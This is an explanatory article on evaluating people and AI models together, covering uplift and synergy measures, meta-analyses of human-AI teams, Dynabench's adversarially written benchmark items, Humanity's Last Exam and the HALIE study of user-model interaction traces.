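# Evaluating people and AI together: interactive frameworks and why AI laboratories rarely report them

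## What it means to test a person and a model together

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Developers use the results to compare models, customers to choose between them, and safety teams to judge whether a model could help someone do harm. In most of these tests, the model completes a task or answers a question alone, and a program or a grader scores the answer. In ordinary use, a person usually decides what to ask, reads the reply, may ask again, and then acts on only some of it. Since about 2020, several research groups have tried to include that person in the test.

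Results on medical questions can change greatly when a person uses the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten written medical scenarios to three language models from 2024, and the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models on the same scenarios named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge. A health service that relied only on the 94.9% figure would have greatly overestimated how well a chatbot would help patients.

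### The terms

The 94.9% comes from a model-alone evaluation, in which the model produces the answer or does the task without a person. The 34.5% comes from a pair evaluation, which measures what a person and a model achieve together, or what the person experiences while working with the model.

Many model-alone evaluations are static benchmarks, which reuse a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for every model. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons for the format's success: fixed tasks let testers compare many models cheaply and repeat the comparison later, and a score for a single answer is easy to interpret.

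To evaluate a person and a model together, researchers usually keep an interaction trace, the full record of a session, including prompts, replies, edits and timing. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a trace as a sequence of states (roughly, the text on the user's screen) and actions (typing, clicking "send"). With a trace, researchers can see whether a bad result began with a vague question, a wrong reply or a good reply that the user ignored, which they can't tell from the final answer alone.

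To find out whether a model caused a difference in results, researchers run a randomised trial. They randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, so the groups should be alike on average in everything else. Few such trials appear in release reports (the system cards, model cards or announcements in which laboratories publish test results for new models). Human uplift studies, one kind of these trials, sometimes do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in these documents, describes them as studies in which people attempt difficult tasks, such as completing a biological protocol, with and without AI.

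### Four roles for a person in a test

A test can involve people and still say nothing about how well anyone works with the model. It depends on the role they have.

People can take part in an evaluation as authors, judges or users. Authors write the items. For a static benchmark, they usually finish before the first model is tested. In human-in-the-loop collection, they write while a live model answers, and they keep the items it fails. Judges rate outputs or pick the better of two. Users work on a task with the model, and the score comes from their results or their own accounts of the work. Lee and colleagues separate the user's first-person view from the judge's third-party view because only the user can report some things, such as whether the work was enjoyable or the text felt like their own.

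The remaining role is the simulated user, a language model that plays the person in a conversation with the model under test. This method is cheap and quick, but no person takes part, so the score at best predicts the result of a pair evaluation. In the medical trial, it predicted that result poorly.

The same person can be both user and judge, as when someone chats with two anonymous models and then votes for the better one. The vote shows which model the person preferred, but not whether they got anything done.

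The word "interactive" causes some confusion because an interactive evaluation doesn't always involve a person. Xuan and colleagues call a setting interactive when a system acts in a loop with something outside itself, such as a person or software, and its earlier behaviour affects what it encounters next. In WebArena a model navigates websites, in OSWorld it operates a computer, and in AppWorld it acts through a set of apps. No person works with the model in any of the three, so these are model-alone evaluations, however many steps the task takes. In tau-bench the model does talk to a user, but another language model plays that user.

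*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines a study in which people examine single replies as static, while an automated test with a realistic, adaptive simulated user can count as interactive. A test can therefore be interactive without being a pair evaluation, which must measure a person's result or experience.

### Uplift and synergy

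Suppose a person working alone scores 60 out of 100 on some task, the model alone scores 80, and the two together score 75. Two subtractions describe how the pair did:

- uplift = pair − person alone = 75 − 60 = +15
- synergy = pair − the better of person alone and model alone = 75 − 80 = −5

Both figures are correct. Uplift exceeds synergy by the model's lead over the person, here 20 points, and the two are equal when the person is at least as good as the model. Synergy can therefore never be larger than uplift. They have opposite signs only when the pair scores above the person but below the model, which makes uplift positive and synergy negative.

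A person and a model together can easily score lower than the model alone. Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the person sees each answer and has the last word. If the person changes nine right answers to wrong ones and corrects four wrong ones, the pair scores 75. The pair beats the model only if the person corrects more answers than they get wrong by overruling the model, and that takes some skill at telling when the model is wrong.

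Uplift helps in deciding whether to give people the tool. It is the right measure where a person has to stay in charge for legal, ethical or safety reasons. For example, if a doctor must sign the diagnosis anyway, the tool's benefit to the hospital is the rise from 60 to 75. Uplift also suits questions about misuse, such as whether access to a model makes an attacker more capable. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that tests for dangerous capabilities are essentially tests of a human-AI team.

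Synergy helps in deciding whether to pair a person with a model at all. If nothing requires a person's involvement and the score captures everything that matters, a synergy of −5 is a reason to let the model work alone. But the score often misses something important. An average can hide rare but very serious errors, and including a person who catches them may be worth losing a few points.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always show. The formula can still give a negative uplift, as it did in the medical trial, where people without the models were more likely to name a relevant condition than people with them.

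*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) raises a deeper objection to the baseline, arguing that comparisons of this kind leave out tasks that neither partner could attempt alone. It draws on work by Riedl and Weidmann, who separately estimated people's ability to solve problems alone and with an AI, and found that these were distinct traits. Skill at inferring what others think and know predicted how well people worked with the AI but not how well they worked alone. If that holds up, evaluators have to measure a pair's score directly, because they can't calculate it from the person's score and the model's score.

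### What the experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) is the most thorough attempt to pool such measurements. It covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. It uses Hedges' g to put accuracy, error rates and quality ratings on one scale. Hedges' g divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread) and corrects for small samples.

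People in these experiments did better with AI than without it, with an average uplift of +0.64, a medium to large effect. But people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with an average synergy of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Synergy was −0.27 in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 in creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text or an image. The difference is statistically significant, but the +0.19 is not distinguishable from zero because it rests on only 34 comparisons. About 85% of the data came from decision tasks, so the overall average mostly reflects those.

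It mattered even more which partner was stronger. Where people alone beat the AI alone, synergy averaged +0.46, and where the AI was better it averaged −0.54. One set of experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong shows both patterns with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Uplift | Synergy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
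| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's answer. The numbers are consistent with this hypothesis but don't confirm it.

In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision, so the averages provide little evidence about other ways to split the work. Results also varied enormously between experiments, which makes the averages a weak guide to how any particular person and AI will perform together. The systems are old, and most were conventional classifiers that output a label without any conversation.

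Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since updated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, this time covering only generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and their October 2026 run included 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons. Average uplift was +0.53 and average synergy was −0.35, so the pattern held despite an almost complete change of studies and technology. The confidence intervals of the two analyses overlap, and the new synergy figure is −0.20 without eight outlying experiments, so the lower figure doesn't show that synergy has declined.

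The synergy estimate is also much weaker than the uplift estimate, because only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. The other 397 can show that a tool helped people, but not whether people with the tool did better than the tool alone. Smaller experiments reported larger uplift, a common sign that disappointing results went unpublished. The agents that extracted the data may also have made errors, and the human checks on their work were small. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the models in it probably lag behind those now in use.

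Pairs did better on both measures when the person and the AI divided the labour, for instance by taking different sub-tasks, which suggests a remedy. The analysis cannot show that the division caused the gain, but this is plausible because a person who never reviews the model's best work cannot make it worse.

Large positive synergy does occur, most easily where the model alone is weak. In *CentaurEval* (2025), a test of programming with AI agents, people paired with agents far outperformed Claude Sonnet 4 on its own, which solved 0.67% of the tasks in one condition and 2.89% in another. Much stronger coding models have appeared since. Once a model outscores the person, each further gain in its solo score increases the score a pair needs to show positive synergy.

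### The most accurate model and the best partner

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that a developer choosing between two versions of a model can be wrong to give users the one that scores higher alone.

In one set-up, the model recommends an answer and states its confidence, and the person either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and works the case out. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point and a wrong one lose 1 point. Working the case out always gives the right answer, but the effort takes off half a point, so it earns 0.5 points. Accepting a recommendation that has probability *c* of being right earns *c* − (1 − *c*), or 2*c* − 1, on average. The person should therefore accept when *c* is at least 0.75 and otherwise work the case out.

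Now take two invented models and 100 cases:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases with full confidence (all right) | 50 | 60 |
| Cases with low confidence | 50, of which 35 right | 40, of which 20 right |
| Accuracy alone | 85% | 80% |
| Points alone | 70 | 60 |
| Points with the person | 75 | 80 |

Model A scores higher than Model B in any evaluation of the models alone. Model B is better when paired with a person, because it leaves the person ten fewer cases to work out. Model A's extra accuracy is in cases where its confidence is only 70%, and the person redoes those anyway. Both pairs end with 100 right answers, so Model B's whole advantage is the effort it saves. A test that recorded only the accuracy of final answers would not show this advantage.

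Bansal and colleagues then trained classifiers directly for the pair's expected score. On an artificial dataset built to show the effect, a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to about 69%, while the pair's expected score rose from 0.52 to above 0.60. The results were less convincing on four real datasets, which covered lending, credit risk, reoffending and hospital deaths. Expected scores, which give credit for well-placed confidence, mostly rose, but the points the pair would actually have earned fell on all four. The person was also simulated throughout, by a formula that always followed the 0.75 rule. The work shows that the two rankings can differ, but not how often they do.

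*Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (2017) describes an earlier experiment, a game in which a player tries to identify a secret image by questioning an AI that can see it. The experiment compared two versions of the AI. One had done better than the other when another program asked the questions, but it had no advantage with human players.

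## Dynabench and questions written to beat the current model

Around 2020, language benchmarks were becoming obsolete almost as fast as researchers could build them. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was released in 2018, and its makers thought existing methods could not solve it. Within a year it was saturated, meaning that top models scored so high that the test no longer separated them, according to Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) in *Dynabench*. Earlier benchmarks had lasted much longer. Models took about 15 years to approach human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about seven to pass it on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, according to Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial NLI*.

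The makers of SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, asked other researchers for tasks in 2019 and had to reject most of what they received. A single model, Google's BERT, already did as well on those tasks as a majority vote of crowdworkers. By 2021 models had effectively saturated the eight tasks that remained, Bowman and Dahl (2021) report in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*

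The high scores were also misleading. Models that outscored people on a benchmark still failed simple cases that experts wrote to test the same skill. One reason was that crowdworkers had left accidental clues in the items, so a model could often pick the right answer without reading the passage.

Dynabench, a web platform from Facebook AI Research and several universities, tried to deal with both problems by having people write test items against a live model. The items the model failed went into the next test, and when a better model came along, people would write new items against that one.

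### How a round works

Nie and colleagues had already tried the procedure before Dynabench adopted it. Their task was natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct given the passage (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). One round went as follows:

1. A paid writer received a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a statement to fit.
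2. The live model classified the statement, and the writer saw the probability it gave to each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it was wrong, the writer explained why they thought it had failed.
3. Two other people checked each item that the model got wrong, and a third broke ties. The researchers threw out items on which the checkers and the writer still disagreed.
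4. The researchers set aside some of the confirmed errors as a test set. They trained a stronger model on the remaining items, including those the old model had got right, and began a new round against it.

In one item, the passage defines a melee weapon as a weapon for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The writer, who had to contradict the passage, wrote that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat. The model chose entailment. Two of the three checkers agreed with the writer and one chose neutral, so the item was kept.

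The writers faced BERT in the first round and RoBERTa, a stronger model from Facebook, in the next two. In those later rounds, the system randomly picked one of several copies of RoBERTa each turn so writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy.

### The validated model error rate

Kiela and colleagues score the live model by its validated model error rate (vMER):

vMER = model errors that other people confirmed ÷ all items written

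In the first round of Adversarial NLI, the model disagreed with the writer on about 297 of every 1,000 items. The checkers confirmed 183 of those as model errors, so the vMER was 18.3%. Without checking, the measured error rate would have been 29.7%.

| Adversarial NLI | Items | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors (vMER) | Average tries | Average seconds per confirmed error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
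| Round 1 (BERT) | 19,000 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 | 199 |
| Round 2 (RoBERTa) | 47,000 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 | 355 |
| Round 3 (RoBERTa, retrained) | 103,000 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 | 284 |

The writers found the model much harder to beat after the first round. About half of the apparent errors in rounds 2 and 3 also failed the check, up from 38% in round 1.

The vMER rose slightly in round 3, when Nie and colleagues added passages from news, fiction, debates and other sources. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.92%, so the overall rise doesn't mean that the model got worse. The vMER depends on the writers and their material as well as on the model, so it can rank models only if the writers and material stay the same.

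Kiela and colleagues report one figure for each of Dynabench's first four tasks, and they warn against comparing them because the models and interfaces differed:

| Dynabench task | Rounds | Items | vMER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

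The NLI figure of 33.24% is puzzling because nearly all of those items appear to come from the first three rounds of Adversarial NLI, where the overall vMER was 9.52%. The fourth round had only just begun and seems to have added about 1,000 items. Even if the model had failed all of them, the combined rate would be about 10%. The two papers probably counted errors or items differently, but Kiela and colleagues don't explain the gap, so the 33.24% figure is a poor basis for any claim about how often people could fool the model.

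### Tests that depend on the model they attacked

A test made from one model's mistakes is unfair to that model. Suppose an old model fails 10 of 100 questions and those 10 become the new test. A new model that fails 10 different questions scores 100%, although it is no more accurate than the old one. Bowman and Dahl argue that this rewards researchers for building models that are different but not better. The method can also remove whole skills from a test, because the old model makes no errors on skills it has mastered.

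The scores in Adversarial NLI fit this concern. After training on the same data, RoBERTa beat XLNet on two ordinary NLI benchmarks and on round 1, where the writers had tried to fool BERT. XLNet did better on round 2 (50.7% against 48.9%) and round 3 (48.3% against 44.4%), where the writers had tried to fool RoBERTa. This is only one pair of models, and the gaps are small.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test, mostly using software instead of human writers. They took four existing datasets and removed the items that were easy for a chosen model, repeating this with 18 models. The ranking depended on which model was used as the filter, and that model nearly always fell several places. On one NLI dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering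 with the strongest model. The scores were then so close together that a few items could change the ranking.

Stronger filters also left more items on which human annotators disagreed about the answer, so some of the added difficulty may have come from ambiguous or mislabelled items.

Phang and colleagues saw similar signs in two datasets that people had written to fool live models, one of them Adversarial NLI. The items were harder for every model and seemed hardest for the model they were written to fool. But the researchers studied only two of the targeted models, so they drew no firm conclusion about human-written items.

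Kiela and colleagues accept that a dataset can depend too heavily on the model its questions were written to beat. They suggest writing questions against several different kinds of model at once, and their fourth NLI round used two. They would also score new models on all earlier rounds and on good static tests, so that older skills are still measured. These steps would reduce the problem, but the researchers concede that nobody can put a future model in the loop.

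Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary benchmarks, with better labels and more or harder items. They also see a place for occasional competitions in which people attack several systems and the organisers compare how hard each is to beat. These competitions avoid the unfairness because each system faces its own attackers.

### Whether the items make good training data

Dynabench was also meant to produce better models, since each round's items would help train the next model. The hate speech task gave some early support for this idea. Trained analysts, not crowdworkers, wrote the items over four rounds, and the final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests.

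Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) found a serious drawback in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool the model BERT, questions that would fool the model ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same passages and earned the same base pay, with a $0.15 bonus for each question that fooled a model. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

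Training on the adversarial questions usually improved results on other adversarial tests, by 6 to 9 percentage points in one comparison, but usually worsened them elsewhere. When BERT was trained on ordinary questions instead, it did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets, and by more than 10 points on 6 of them.

The questions suggest why. BERT seems to have been good at dates and people, so writers who wanted the bonus avoided those topics. Among 1,130 questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who", compared with 148 and 220 among the same number of ordinary questions. Models also did better when trained on a random sample of the adversarial writers' questions than when trained only on those that fooled BERT, even though keeping only those questions is the central idea of the method.

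Kiela and colleagues anticipated some of this. They recommend mixing adversarial and ordinary data, and they defend the focus on hard cases because a system in a critical role has to cope with the worst case as well as the average one. That's a reasonable argument for using hard cases as a stress test, but the resulting score doesn't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

Kaushik and colleagues may also have stopped too soon, after a single round. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds and compared three groups of writers. One group worked with no model, one with a fixed model, and one with a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements. For the final test, NLI researchers wrote about 1,000 items without using a model.

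Ordinary data did best for the first four rounds and then levelled off. By round 20, a model trained on data from the group with the retrained model made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary data. More rounds can therefore help, at least on a small scale. The experiment used only ten paragraphs, and the test items were about the same ten, so it gives little evidence about new material, where Kaushik and colleagues had found the losses.

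### A mathematical limit on repeated rounds

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked whether models are guaranteed to keep improving as the rounds continue. In their main set-up, developers can always train a model to some small error rate ε on whatever data they receive, and annotators then find all of its errors. The next round's data is a mixture of the original data and the errors found so far. The final answer is the majority vote of all the models.

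If ε is 1%, the first model fails on 1% of cases. The second round's data is half original data and half the first model's errors, so to stay within 1% error overall, the second model can fail on at most 2% of those errors. Both models therefore fail together on at most 0.02% of all cases. A vote among three models is wrong only where at least two of them fail, so after three rounds the error is on the order of ε², far below ε.

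The guarantee stops improving there because each old set of errors becomes a smaller part of the mixture as the rounds go on. With 20 equal parts, a new model could fail on 20% of one old set and still meet the 1% target. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds and any choice of proportions, there are cases where the error stays at or above ε²/8. They also analyse a nested design, in which sequences of rounds feed into further sequences. This design reduces the error to the order of ε³ but needs at least nine rounds and much more organisation.

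Wrong or disputed labels make the problem worse. No model can reliably predict a random label, so items with such labels keep being counted as model errors and can make up a large share of the data. Dynabench's validation step guards against this but can't remove every ambiguous item.

The theorem doesn't contradict the 20-round experiment, because it shows only that progress can stall. Wallace and colleagues may have had a favourable case. Still, in simulations with one image dataset and one NLI dataset, Shirali and colleagues found that the error stopped short of zero however long they continued, even though zero was attainable. Anyone paying for a long series of rounds should probably check for gains along the way.

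Collecting questions this way costs more than ordinary collection. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of a validated Adversarial NLI item at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary NLI datasets. They expected costs to rise as models improved, but hoped the tests would stay useful for longer.

### What became of the platform

Facebook first expanded Dynabench with *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), a service that runs uploaded models in the cloud and records their speed, memory use and robustness as well as accuracy. In a blog post also called *Dynaboard* (2021), Facebook AI promised evolving benchmarks that "won't saturate". *Dynatask* (2022) then introduced a software library to help other researchers set up their own tasks.

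Facebook later handed the platform to MLCommons, the engineering consortium behind the MLPerf hardware benchmarks. In its announcement, MLCommons reported more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 contributed examples. The platform was originally designed for people to try to fool a model, but MLCommons planned to use it for DataPerf, a competition about dataset quality. Facebook Research's *dynabench* code page now directs visitors to the MLCommons version.

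It is unclear how much Dynabench was used in 2025 and 2026. A run of MLCommons headlines from June to November 2025 covers hardware, AI agents and attempts to bypass safety rules, but none mentions Dynabench. This is weak evidence of disuse, since a platform can stay in use without making news.

The first four tasks were also limited to items with a label or short answer that a program could mark. Kiela and colleagues said that open-ended writing would need more research. Chatbots, which mostly produce open-ended writing, soon became the main systems to evaluate.

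### Humanity's Last Exam

Researchers continued to screen questions against current models after the plan for endless rounds ended. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used this screening to build a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, organised the project and recruited subject experts from around the world. Kiela and colleagues had predicted that expert question writers would become essential as models grew harder to fool.

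Each question needed one clear, checkable answer that a quick internet search wouldn't find. Before an expert could submit a question, the organisers' system put it to leading models and rejected it if they answered correctly. Reviewers with graduate-level training then gave feedback on the remaining questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers made the final selection. After publication, the organisers invited the public to report faulty questions. They also kept a private set of questions, which can reveal whether a model has merely learned the public ones.

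After that, the question set stayed fixed, so Humanity's Last Exam is a static benchmark. Laboratories can run it without recruiting anyone, and they include its scores in release reports.

In early 2025 the best model in the paper scored 8% on the full set, and the models often gave wrong answers with high stated confidence. Scores were low partly because the screening had removed the questions that leading models could answer. BERT scored zero on the first Adversarial NLI test for the same reason. The 8% score was therefore weak evidence of how models would do on expert questions in general. Screening against the models of the day kept the test hard only for a time, and newer models have scored much higher.

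Dynabench and Humanity's Last Exam both use human-in-the-loop collection, but neither measures how well a person and an AI system perform together. Kiela and colleagues say Dynabench's error rate shows how well AI systems perform "when interacting with humans", but those humans are trying to make the system fail. In Humanity's Last Exam, the experts finish their work before the scored test, and the model answers alone. A chemist who wrote one of the questions might solve similar problems faster with the model's help, or might be misled by its confident mistakes, and the score would be the same either way.

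## HALIE and the measurement of whole conversations

After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, companies built hundreds of writing tools and other applications on it. Mina Lee, then a doctoral student at Stanford, was dissatisfied with claims that such tools made people write ten times faster, because she saw little evidence for them. She describes this in an interview, *On the subjectivity of human-language model interactions*. She first responded with CoAuthor, a dataset of people writing with GPT-3. Lee and colleagues then took on a larger project, HALIE (Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation), which they posted in December 2022 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. Unlike Dynabench's writers, HALIE's participants used a model to get something done, such as solving a crossword or writing a metaphor.

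### How a session becomes data

People use a model through a system. Lee and colleagues divide the system into the language model, the user interface and the "system logic" that connects them. Each action by the user changes the system's state (mainly the text on the screen), until the user ends the session. If the action calls on the model, this takes three steps:

1. The system builds a prompt from the current state.
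2. It sends the prompt to the model, with settings such as how random the reply should be.
3. It shows the reply, perhaps as a single answer or as a list of suggestions.

Each of these steps can change the result even when the model stays the same. In the crossword system, for example, players see the whole chat but the model receives only their latest message. A player who writes "no, the other one" will probably get a useless reply, and may blame the model.

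HALIE applies only when a person uses the model. It excludes tests in which another model plays the user or the judge, and tests in which people only read and rate replies.

### Three axes

Lee and colleagues classify every measure in three ways. It can cover the finished output or the process that led to it. It can reflect the user's own view or that of a third party, which includes automatic scoring. And it can concern quality, such as accuracy, or preference, such as enjoyment or a feeling of ownership over the text. Ordinary benchmarks use just one of the eight possible combinations, the quality of the output as a third party sees it. HALIE has 47 measures across its five tasks, and Lee and colleagues count only 10 as standard.

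Suppose a crossword player needs the surname of a vice president who resigned (AGNEW). The player asks TextDavinci, one of the models in the study, and it names Richard Nixon, who resigned as president. NIXON also has five letters, so the player enters it and notices the mistake only when a crossing word doesn't fit. The player then asks for the two vice presidents who resigned, and the model names Spiro Agnew and Nixon. The player corrects the entry, keeps playing until the 30 minutes are up and fills in a survey. This session is invented, but both of TextDavinci's replies are real.

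| Crossword measure | Covers | Whose view | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct letters and clues | Output | Third party | Quality |
| Number of messages sent | Process | Third party | Preference |
| Rating of the replies' fluency | Output | User | Quality |
| Rating of the model's helpfulness | Process | User | Quality |
| Rating of enjoyment | Process | User | Preference |

A standard test would use only the first row and give AGNEW full marks. The trace also records the wrong answer and the time the player lost because of it, and the survey records what the player thought of the help.

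Some of the classifications are debatable. Lee and colleagues treat more messages as a sign that players like using the model in the crosswords, but as a sign of wasted effort in question answering. Someone who sends 40 messages could be having fun or making no progress, and the message count would be the same in both cases.

### Five tasks and four models

| Task | What users did | People | Time and pay |
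| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social dialogue | Chatted about an everyday situation | 189 | 10 minutes, $3 |
| Question answering | Took a ten-question quiz, with a model's help on half the questions | 342 | 15 minutes, $5 |
| Crosswords | Worked on one of five puzzles, with a model in a chat window | 350 | 30 minutes, $10 |
| Summarisation | Corrected a model's summaries of ten news articles | 39 | 30 minutes, $10 |
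| Metaphor writing | Wrote sentences to express a given metaphor, with suggestions from a model | 32 | 10 minutes, $4 |

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each lived in the United States and had completed more than 10,000 jobs on the site. Their sessions produced 1,015 traces.

Three of the four models were versions of GPT-3. Davinci was a large model without instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests. TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage both had this training. The fourth model, Jumbo, was a competitor from AI21 Labs, also without instruction tuning.

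### Did the best model alone also help people most?

Question answering gives the most direct comparison, because the researchers also tested the models alone on the quiz questions. They took six questions from each of five subjects in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. In nutrition, TextBabbage scored lowest alone but tied for first when people used it. In US foreign policy, Davinci scored highest alone and Jumbo lowest, but people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci.

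Lee and colleagues say such reversals were a minority. The reversals are also weak evidence, because with six questions per subject, one answer changes a model's solo score by 17 percentage points.

In two of the quiz's subjects, people with a model did significantly better than the model alone, which is positive synergy. The synergy was negative in US foreign policy, where TextDavinci and Davinci both did better without people.

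| Model | Quiz accuracy with the model | Helpfulness in the quiz (out of 5) | Crossword letters correct | Helpfulness in the crosswords (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextDavinci | 69% | 4.60 | 63% | 3.14 |
| TextBabbage | 52% | 3.84 | 47% | 2.27 |
| Davinci | 48% | 3.52 | 55% | 1.92 |
| Jumbo | 54% | 3.26 | 56% | 2.20 |

Everyone answered half of the quiz without help, which allows a rough estimate of uplift. Over all questions, accuracy was 58% in TextDavinci's group and 49% to 52% in the other three. Excluding the answers given with a model's help, accuracy was about 50% in each group. TextDavinci therefore added about 20 points, and the other models changed accuracy by only a few points in either direction.

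Lee and colleagues are more cautious about this result. Their regression suggested that TextDavinci's users were better at the quiz to begin with. But the regression seems to have assumed that every model gave the same benefit, since its estimates rise by exactly eight points for all four. If one model helped much more than the others, such a regression would count some of that help as its users' existing ability.

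In summarisation, outside raters judged 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the article, against 65% of TextDavinci's. But users edited TextBabbage's summaries the most and rated it less helpful than TextDavinci (3.40 against 4.20 out of 5). TextBabbage copied long stretches of the articles, which keeps a summary accurate but may not make it a good draft. Users also rated TextBabbage's summaries the most consistent, so the gap seems to be between an accurate summary and one that is easy to edit, although Lee and colleagues present it as a disagreement between users and outside raters.

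The other two tasks, social dialogue and metaphor writing, are less informative. In social dialogue, users rated TextDavinci highest on most questions but were just as inclined to keep talking to Davinci, whose replies were more specific. For example, all five of TextDavinci's sample replies to "I have a cat" included a question about the cat's name. In metaphor writing, TextDavinci's users were the most satisfied and outside raters preferred sentences written with Davinci, but neither difference was statistically significant.

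### Wrong answers that seemed helpful

The crosswords give the best evidence that users can misjudge how much a model helps them. Players using TextBabbage got the fewest letters right, but they rated it second for fluency, helpfulness, ease and enjoyment. Those using TextDavinci rated it the most helpful on all five puzzles, but they were significantly more accurate on only one and significantly less accurate on another.

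Lee and colleagues suspect that fluent, confident wording led players to believe false answers. TextBabbage, for example, gave one player the answer that the United States had won the 2018 World Cup.

This evidence has two limits. Every crossword player had a model, so the study can compare models but can't show whether anyone would have done better alone. Each puzzle also had only about 17 or 18 players per model.

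Users also got offensive replies to innocent requests. Crossword players often typed fragments such as "japanese car", and the models sometimes returned sexually explicit text. Lee and colleagues found 12 toxic replies from Davinci, 8 from Jumbo, 5 from TextBabbage and 3 from TextDavinci. They suspect that short fragments resemble video captions and comments in the training data. A benchmark of complete, well-written questions would probably miss this problem.

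### What the traces show

In 2023, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published a closer reading of more than 1,000 traces, focusing on the quiz and the crosswords. It shows several ways in which a user's results can differ from a benchmark's.

One factor is how users word their questions. The same model answered a standard version of a question correctly but invented poll results when a user's version included the word "impeached". Users easily spotted some errors, such as a wrong name they recognised, but a made-up statistic was much harder to catch.

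Models also contradicted themselves, especially when users asked them to confirm an answer. This misled some people, while others learned to repeat a question and trust the answer only if it stayed the same. Confident language made some users more trusting and others more careful.

Sometimes a poor reply was still useful. Jumbo's repetitive, incoherent text led one player to the answer "strudel". For the same clue, instruction-tuned models gave fluent but wrong answers, including that Kirschwasser, a cherry brandy, is a type of pastry. A test that only marks replies right or wrong would give Jumbo's reply no credit.

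The post gives examples of these patterns but doesn't count them, so it can't show how common any of them was.

### What still holds with newer models

All four models are long obsolete, so their scores, rankings and numbers of toxic replies don't show which model to use today. Some of the skills users learned are also out of date. Users of Davinci or Jumbo found that typing "cancer is caused by" worked better than asking what causes cancer, because these models tended to continue a text instead of answering a question. Lee and colleagues think later training for chat may have narrowed the gap between how models perform alone and how they perform with users.

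HALIE's formal scheme doesn't depend on any particular model. Its warning against substituting helpfulness ratings for measured results doesn't either, since the crosswords show that the two can diverge. Stanford CRFM got several of the same wrong answers from ChatGPT and Llama 2, and pointed to similar misjudgements of GPT-4 by people using it for mathematics, which the CheckMate study examined. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues is stronger evidence, because it found a large gap between 2024 models alone and the same models with users, though HALIE's data can't show how large the gap is now.

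### Weaknesses of the method

Crowd workers are convenient to study, but someone who earns a fixed fee for a quiz has less reason to check an answer than someone who will act on it. The study may therefore exaggerate how readily people accept mistakes. In a hospital or an office, the stakes and the users' expertise would both affect how often they do so.

The sessions lasted at most about half an hour, and users were still changing how they wrote prompts. The models might rank differently after users had practiced for a month.

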